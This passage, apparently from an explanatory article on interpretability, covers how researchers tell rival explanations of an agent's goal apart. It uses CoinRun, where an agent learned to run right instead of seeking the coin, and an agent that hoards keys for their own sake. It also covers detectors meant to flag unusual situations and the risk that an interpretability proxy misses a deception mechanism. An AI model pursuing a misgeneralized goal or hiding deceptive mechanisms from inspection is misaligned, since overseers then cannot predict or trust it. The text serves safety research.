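In the CoinRun example, "go to the coin" and "run right" predict the same action until the agent reaches the coin, so this flag appears later than the DI's, but it appears exactly where the choice of explanation affects the prediction. The flag would also appear for a fast car with a short gap in the driving example, where one tree splits on speed and the other on gap.

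This method can find only rivals that the recorded variables can express. If the coin's position wasn't recorded, nobody can fit a "go to the coin" surrogate, and all the surrogates may agree on "run right". Refitting with different random settings can reveal some alternatives. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, give the example of sparse autoencoders, which break a neural network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret, and which may learn different features from different random starting points.

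### Interventions that separate the rivals

If the engineers can query the agent, the most useful states to try are those where rival explanations predict different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "distinguishing levels" for game levels in which the intended goal and a substitute for it call for different behavior. A state where the explanations disagree can be close to the reference data.

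One intervention may leave several explanations possible. Moving the coin showed that Langosco and colleagues' agent was not seeking it, but the agent might have been running to the end wall rather than simply running right. The researchers therefore made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, which supports the explanation that it was simply running right.

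A separate part of the same system estimates future reward, and its estimates were highest just before the wall. Someone who used them to explain the agent would have concluded that its goal was to reach the wall and mispredicted its actions.

Engineers also have to measure an outcome that differs between the explanations. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023) got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but this is weak evidence that it was seeking the coin, because a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The coin is often on the way. The researchers observed that their trained agent ran right past the coin instead of seeking it out.

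Another game rewards the agent for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* counts the keys the agent carries when it can reach at most three chests. Carrying more than three suggests that the agent has learned to collect keys for their own sake.

Interventions can distinguish only between explanations somebody has thought of. They may also create situations the agent never met in training, such as a wall it can run through, and the results may not carry over to ordinary levels.

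### The agent's internals

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) tested whether a CoinRun agent could recognise the moved coin as unusual and ask for help. An expert agent took over for a step whenever a detector gave a warning. Some detectors used the agent's uncertainty about its next action, and others looked for anomalies in the image or in the agent's internal features. Over 1,000 levels, no detector did better than asking for help at random times at the same rate.

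To test how well a helper could do, the researchers trained two directly on levels with moved coins. The helper that received the image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that received only the agent's internal features called the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin.

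This evidence is indirect, because the second helper might have ignored information that was there. But it fits a test by Langosco and colleagues, in which the coin made no discernible difference to their agent's estimates of future reward.

The missing warning is useful evidence for someone who wants to predict the agent, though it is a serious problem for someone who wants the agent to get the coin. An agent that doesn't represent the coin can't react to it, so "run right" should remain a good explanation wherever the coin is.

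*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) avoids the need for a surrogate by training the agent as a decision tree. Because the tree is the policy, it can't misdescribe the agent. In a small grid world with lava, reading the tree showed that the agent had learned to follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava, but not to seek the goal. This approach doesn't help explain a neural network that is already in use.

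Researchers often build readable proxies for a large neural network's internal computation as well as its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of this work, describes a "proxy fidelity problem". Two networks can produce the same outputs through different computations, so a proxy may have extra mechanisms or be missing some of the original's.

This matters most when researchers look for something dangerous in a proxy. Barez and colleagues argue that if researchers look for a mechanism that produces deception and find none, they can conclude only that they did not find one in the proxy. The original model may still have one.

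High fidelity is little reassurance, because a surrogate that omits a mechanism affecting one input in 100,000 loses at most 0.001 percentage points of fidelity. The omission may matter only on new kinds of input, as with the simplified transformers that Friedman and colleagues tested.

Barez and colleagues suggest interchange interventions as a partial remedy. Researchers run the original network on two inputs and copy part of its internal activity from one run into the other. They make the corresponding change in the proxy, then check whether both outputs change in the same way. Matching changes are evidence that the proxy's mechanism also exists in the original, at least for the inputs tested. But these tests may never reveal a mechanism that the proxy lacks, because the proxy has no counterpart to exchange.
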